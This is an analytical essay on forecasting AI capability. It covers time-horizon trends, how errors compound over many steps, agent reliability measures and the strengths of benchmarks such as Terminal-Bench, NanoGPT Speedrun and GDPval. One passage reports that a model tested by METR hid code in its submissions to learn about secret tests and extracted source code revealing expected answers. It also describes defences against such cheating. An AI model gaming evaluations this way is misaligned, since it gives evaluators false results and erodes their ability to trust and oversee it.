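Some critics think trend lines for AI have a more basic fault, because AI ability may have no scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Without such a scale, we can't say that progress is steady or accelerating. Temperature has one, since a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But a model that scores 60% on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one that scores 40%, though not 50% better, and the next 20 points may be much harder or easier to gain.

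Combining many tests doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by assuming an S-shaped curve that turns scores into distances. In the index's arbitrary units, a model that scores 27% on a typical test is one unit below the test's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. A curve with a different shape could fit the scores about as well and give different distances.

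Hours are a real unit, but they measure the length of a task rather than the ability of the AI doing it. A slightly harder problem may take a person ten times as long, so horizons could grow exponentially while ability rose in a straight line. Treating hours as ability also leads to an absurd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to Opus 4.5's horizon of about five, so that one update would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

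The critics also question the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons. Test designers began writing harder tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning just as companies released models that were good at them. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress could look like an acceleration on both measures. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems, though the critics haven't shown that this effect explains all of it.

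One way to test the objection is to compare the forecasts each scale would have given. The longest horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and an hour by March 2025. Continuing to add the same number of minutes each month would have brought it to under two hours in November 2026, doubling every seven months to about 7 hours, and doubling every four months to 32 hours. METR's estimate was about 40 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks along the way and the four-month figure rested on very few models in early 2025. But a scale that counts each doubling as one step clearly predicted much better than one that counts each extra minute as one.

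The critics are right that a chart of time horizons can't show that AI is becoming "exponentially more intelligent", but their argument is much weaker against forecasts of particular events. Whether agents can finish a month-long software project by 2028 doesn't depend on the units we choose for ability, and a scale without equal steps can still predict it well. The AI Futures Project's move from time horizons to uplift also partly avoids the problem, because doing the same work in half the time has a clear meaning, though most estimates of uplift are self-reported.

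### How confident a forecast can be

Forecasters can be fairly confident about checkable tasks one year ahead. The chance that the best time horizon at least doubles by late 2027 is probably around 90%, since it would double even if the doubling time suddenly slowed to 12 months. The exact time horizon is much less certain. Cotra's January forecast, Greenblatt's 170-day trend and the 2025 revenue forecast were all too low by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.7. A forecast of 400 hours for late 2027 should therefore have a range of at least 150 to 1,000 hours, and METR may not have enough long tasks to check it.

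Confidence in three-year forecasts should depend on the kind of work. Agents will very probably be able to finish month-long checkable software tasks by late 2029, because even the slowest projection in the table reaches 320 hours, about two working months. For SAR, which also requires good judgement about research, a probability below 20% or above 80% is hard to defend. METR's assessment of Anthropic is too serious to justify a very low probability. A very high one would require more stable forecasts than the AI Futures Project has produced, and agents that choose research directions better than those in the 2026 tests did.

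The trend line gives reason to expect very capable agents in ten years, but it can't be used to calculate how capable they will be. A forecaster who gives TED-AI less than a 10% chance by late 2036 has to explain why agents that finish year-long software tasks would still fall short of experts in other areas for years. One who gives it more than 90% has to rule out a long halt, a shortage of computing power and a missing ability that automated research can't supply. Forecasts of how much office work will have changed by then deserve even less confidence, because they also depend on how quickly employers adopt the technology. Past accuracy can't narrow the range much, since the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament doesn't come due until 2030.

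## Which tests would show growing competence at multi-step tasks

Tests of long tasks can show within a year or two which forecasts are doing better, provided they measure whether agents complete the whole task. High scores on short tasks aren't enough, because an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most tasks with many steps.

### Why many steps are hard

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job. By LeCun's formula, its chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, its accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5%, but it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps. This doubling in job length would show up on a test of long jobs but barely register on a test of single steps.

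Toby Ord's half-life model, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applies the same reasoning to time, with an equal chance of failing in every minute that a person would need. The longest task an agent can do at a success rate of p is then:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The best agents of November 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which gives:

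| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also implies that to do 40-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon 69 times as long as today's, which is 6.1 doublings. That would take until roughly autumn 2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months.

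Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It now looks slightly wrong, because it implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, while METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 80% horizon at a quarter to a sixth. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was less than a fifth. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) quotes later work in which Ord gives up the constant rate and concludes that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

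### What recovery from mistakes changes

Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which can help as much as making fewer of them. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps make the task fail, and it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%.

AI agents recover from a mistake most easily when something reveals it, such as a program crashing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which was more likely to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The newer models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

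People seem to recover from mistakes better than the agents of early 2025 did. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the data might mix stronger and weaker people.

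Mixing easy and hard tasks can likewise make an agent look as if it recovers when it doesn't. Imagine an agent with a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy kind of task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard kind. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would get these results:

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant-rate prediction from the one-hour average |
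|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 0.01% | 33% | 6% |

The average falls slowly, as if the agent became more reliable during a task, even though its failure rate within each task is constant. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it often is, METR's type of curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays the same or rises during a task.

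Running the agent twice on each task can show whether its failure rate rises during the task. In the example, the chance that two runs at a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%, the same as the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. The two figures always match when the failure rate is constant, because two one-hour runs contain as many opportunities to fail as one two-hour run. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than a single two-hour run does, the failure rate must be rising during the task.

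Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who analyzed METR's data and found that requiring success in all four runs made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, it would be four times shorter. So agents appear to become more likely to fail as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

Even that conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, giving them the same problems at two lengths and checking individual steps. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps every time, although those steps were unchanged. The largest part of the drop probably came from the longer lists the models had to read.

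The tasks were artificial, so the results can't show how large the effect is for the best agents on real work. But they are a good reason not to calculate an agent's success on month-long tasks from its success on day-long ones. Experiments that score individual steps or vary the length of one task, such as Zhao's and those in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), can also help show where an agent starts to go wrong, which a single final score can't.

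### What a good test needs

The steps of a good test depend on each other. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a METR task that takes a programmer about eight hours. The agent must write special code for graphics chips to speed up a tool that replays past trades, without changing what the tool does. It has to find the slow calculations, rewrite them to run in parallel, check that the results still match and measure the speed. If it misunderstands early on how the tool treats a cancelled trade, everything it builds afterwards may run quickly but give wrong results.

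People have to attempt the tasks too, to show whether a score of 40% is poor or superb. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $1.6 million. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Tests must also keep the answers out of agents' reach. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold.

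Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer, has two defences against this. The marking program runs in a separate container, a sealed-off computing environment that the agent can't reach. The organizers also run a deliberately cheating agent on each proposed task before accepting it.

A test can show growing competence only if the best agents still fail some of its tasks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, separated GPT-3, which scored 43.9%, from GPT-4, which scored 86.4%. But about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to roughly 93%, and the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. METR had the same problem in June, when it could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks. Near the top of a test, a single task also has too much influence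 on the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20 hours.

Finally, tests have to be graded by what an expert would accept. SWE-bench Verified passes many code changes that a project's maintainers would reject. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a stricter successor, FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes. A fix that works but copies 200 lines from elsewhere in the program might pass SWE-bench Verified and fail FrontierCode. In a legal test on the same list, by the company Harvey, a document that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

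### How the main tests compare

Agents have already made much of the possible improvement on the tests that forecasters relied on in 2025. The late-2026 results for Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Agents' Last Exam in the table below come from Snorkel AI, a company that helps build such tests. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 result comes from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

| Test | What the agent does | Best score | Main weakness |
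|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes real faults in open-source programs | 72% at the start of 2025, 81% at the end | Maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass |
| OSWorld | Does simple jobs in ordinary computer programs | 24.5% at the start of 2025, 73% at the end | Simple jobs are weak evidence about long ones |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Does 89 technical jobs by typing commands | 83% in mid-2026 | Little room left at the top |
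| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Does 66 harder jobs of the same kind | 71% in late 2026 | Too few tasks to separate close rivals |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Carries out long professional workflows | 47.5% in late 2026 | Covers only work with a checkable result |

Agents' Last Exam has the most room for scores to rise, but the three best models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, scored within one percentage point of each other. It may therefore be better for tracking progress over time than for choosing between models.

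Other tests imitate a whole job. TheAgentCompany puts an agent to work in a simulated software company, where it may have to ask simulated colleagues for information. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, so an agent has to deliver a finished product. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, which shows whether it can stick to a plan.

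A simulated business is easy to run many times, but its customers and suppliers only do what the designers thought of. When Andon Labs, the group behind Vending-Bench, gave newer models real bank accounts, all 15 businesses lost money. A profit in the simulation would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can run a shop. The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to forecasts of office work, but its freelance projects come with a written brief, while much office work consists of working out what needs to be done.

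### Terminal-Bench

Each Terminal-Bench task gives the agent its own small computer and a goal. For example, the agent might have to restore a shop's database that won't start after a failed upgrade, without losing any orders. It might read the error log, find that the upgrade needs a different file format, convert a copy of the data, change the settings and restart the database. A marking program would then check that the database is running and that every order is still there. An agent that cleared the error by starting an empty database would fail the task.

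The organizers have repeatedly had to replace tasks. Snorkel AI reports that version 2.0 dropped the easiest ones, including a "Hello World" exercise. It also dropped a task that involved downloading a YouTube video, because the site kept changing its defences against automated programs. The 142 published entries for version 2.0 had a median score of 44%, and about one in six reached 70%. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 83.4% on version 2.1.

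GPT-5.5 got that score in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. In Terminus 2, a scaffold from the Terminal-Bench team, it scored 78.2%. Changing the scaffold can therefore move a score by five points, as much as many new models do. Epoch AI lists each model only with its best-scoring scaffold. That is reasonable for forecasting what agents can achieve, but it is a poor way to compare the models themselves.

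Small differences on version 4.0 mean even less. Artificial Analysis puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, first with 67.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. Each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points, so about two tasks separate first place from third. If the tasks were a random sample of all such jobs, the sampling error alone would be about six points either way. The order of the top three could therefore easily be due to chance, though a rise from 67% to 90% would be clear evidence of progress.

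### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT Speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. It is a useful test because people have already found most of the easy improvements, so an agent has to find something that skilled competitors missed. METR's version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, adds constraints. METR (2026) relied mainly on this task, and on information from Anthropic, when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

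The contest requires a long chain of decisions. Suppose an agent changes how quickly the model learns at the start of training, and the next run turns out slightly better. The change may have helped, or the random starting values may have been lucky. The agent can check by repeating the run with different starting values, but each repeat takes time it could spend on another idea. If it accepts lucky results, it will build later changes on improvements that don't exist.

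In a related contest run by the company Prime Intellect, some models found a way to test training methods with less computing. Two runs with identical starting values still differ slightly, because graphics chips don't do their calculations in exactly the same way each time, but they differ much less than runs with different starting values. An agent that compares two training methods from the same starting values can therefore detect smaller improvements with the same amount of computing. According to Prime Intellect, nobody had told the models about this, and several rebuilt their testing around it.

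Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models, scored by how much of the gap between the starting method and the human record each model closed. The company's raw scores also show how far each of the best runs had got after a day:

| Model and scaffold | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
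| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 22% | 46% | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

After one day, Fable 5 was only five points ahead of Opus 5, and most of its final lead came later. It also ran three times as long, so the final scores overstate its advantage. But running time doesn't explain all the differences between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol worked for six days and scored no higher than Opus 5 had after one.

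A test of long tasks should measure whether an agent keeps improving over days. In 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts on a set of machine learning problems when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. The agents made their gains early, while the experts kept improving. The results in the table suggest that newer agents keep improving for much longer, though none matched the human record.

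The contest's results vary a lot by chance, and a company could train its models on the published records. The contest also supplies the goal, so it can't show whether an agent would have chosen a problem worth working on.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. In Artificial Analysis' version, agents can use a computer and the web. For example, a property manager might ask for a summary of a year's repair costs. The agent would read the invoices, notice that a plumber charged twice for the same visit, and deliver a spreadsheet with a short memo. A judge then sees two agents' versions without knowing which agent produced each and picks the better one.

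Many such choices produce an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. Under the usual formula, an agent with a lead of d points should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and 400 points about 91%. There is no maximum score, so results won't bunch near the top as they did on MMLU. But the ratings only compare agents with each other. If every agent overlooked the double charge, one of them would still win, and ratings could climb for years before any agent wrote a memo that the manager could use. Including a professional's work in the comparisons would solve this, because an agent that beat it half the time would have matched the professional.

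### Whether an agent can do the same job again

A bank that lets an agent deal with customers needs it to succeed every time. τ³-Banking, a successor to tau-bench, requires agents to find the right rules in a large, disorganized collection of documents and then act on them. A customer might report a card payment they don't recognize. The agent would have to check whether the customer can still dispute it, block the card, open the dispute and order a new card. An agent that gets this right in four runs but blocks the wrong card in the fifth has an 80% success rate, which is too unreliable for unsupervised work with customers.

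The original tau-bench made a stricter measure popular. It is called pass^k, and it is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k of k runs at the same task. If an agent succeeded c times in n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The bank's agent succeeded in four of five runs, so its pass^1 is 80%, pass^2 is 60%, pass^3 is 40%, pass^4 is 20% and pass^5 is zero.

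Averaged over many tasks, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k runs, can separate agents that have the same score on an ordinary leaderboard. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, while another has an 80% chance at every task. Their pass^5 scores are 80% and 33%. If only one of the five runs has to succeed, the second agent is better, because it will solve almost every task. A mathematician who can check each attempt with a proof checker should therefore prefer the second agent, but a bank that needs every run to succeed should prefer the first.

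METR's agents were mostly consistent, with 83% of their sets of repeated runs ending in all successes or all failures. Requiring repeated success still shortens their time horizons considerably. If the ratio in Merlet Echavarría's analysis also holds for the newest agents, an agent with a 40-hour horizon for a single run would have a horizon of only about 17 hours if it had to succeed in all four of four runs.

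*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Narayanan's team, divides reliability into four parts taken from safety-critical engineering: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do).

Predictability could matter most for autonomy, because an agent that asks for help when it is likely to be wrong needs much less supervision. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and gets 20 wrong. If it flags 15 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones as doubtful, a person has to check only those 20, and 75 of the other 80 (about 94%) are correct. If it flagged none, the person would have to check all 100 jobs or accept 20 mistakes.

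Ordinary scores also don't measure safety. A misspelt name and an emptied account count as equal failures, although a bank could tolerate one misspelt name a day but never an emptied account. A test of agents for real work should therefore report the worst thing an agent did as well as how often it succeeded.

### Results that would favour each view

The results in this table would help decide between the three views. The thresholds are judgements based on the forecasts and the state of the field in November 2026.

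| Result to check | Automation within a few years | Steady growth | Slow progress or a need for new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its agents finish 80% of the time, at the end of 2028 | Over 24 hours | 1 to 24 hours | Under 1 hour |
| Outside estimate of how much faster the leading company is improving its models than before October 2025, at the end of 2027 | Over 3 times | 1.3 to 3 times | Under 1.3 times |
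| Date by which experts would accept at least half of agents' papers on 20 unpublished research questions | End of 2027 | 2028 to 2032 | After 2032 |
| Share of American work hours in which people use AI, at the end of 2030 | Over 40% | 10% to 40% | Under 10% |

The first row uses companies' own work because benchmarks have been a poor guide to performance on it. Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon on that work at about 12 minutes. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as horizons do on METR's tasks, it would pass 24 hours by the end of 2028. A longer horizon than that would mean that progress on real work had been at least as fast as on the benchmarks. The horizon would still be under an hour by then only if it doubled less than once every 11 months. For this test to work, OpenAI would need to keep publishing the figure and report any change in the kind of work its researchers delegate.

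The second row starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the figure stayed in that range, it would suggest that AI had given research a large one-time speedup. The view that automation is close depends on each improvement bringing the next one sooner, so the figure should keep rising. Cotra's naive extrapolation has the earliest deadline, with superintelligence by November 2027. If nothing close to that exists by then, the acceleration probably didn't compound, though that wouldn't rule out slower versions of the same view.

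The test in the third row would repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with ten times as many questions. It is the most direct test of research taste, which the AI Futures Project's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on. The reviewers shouldn't know which papers came from agents, and they should also review some papers by people, because reviewers reject human researchers' papers too.

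The fourth row is about adoption, so its result can differ from the others without contradicting them. If agents pass the first three tests early but people still use AI for less than 10% of their work hours in 2030, Kokotajlo will have been right about the technology and Narayanan about the economy.

None of these results would show whether agents can learn on the job, which is what Patel's original argument and Chollet's both depend on. An employer could test this by giving an agent 40 similar jobs over a month, with the feedback a new employee would get but no retraining by the developer. A person would usually do the last ten much better than the first ten. If the best agents still show no such improvement at the end of 2028, the case that a method is missing will be much stronger, even if they can finish very long tasks by then.
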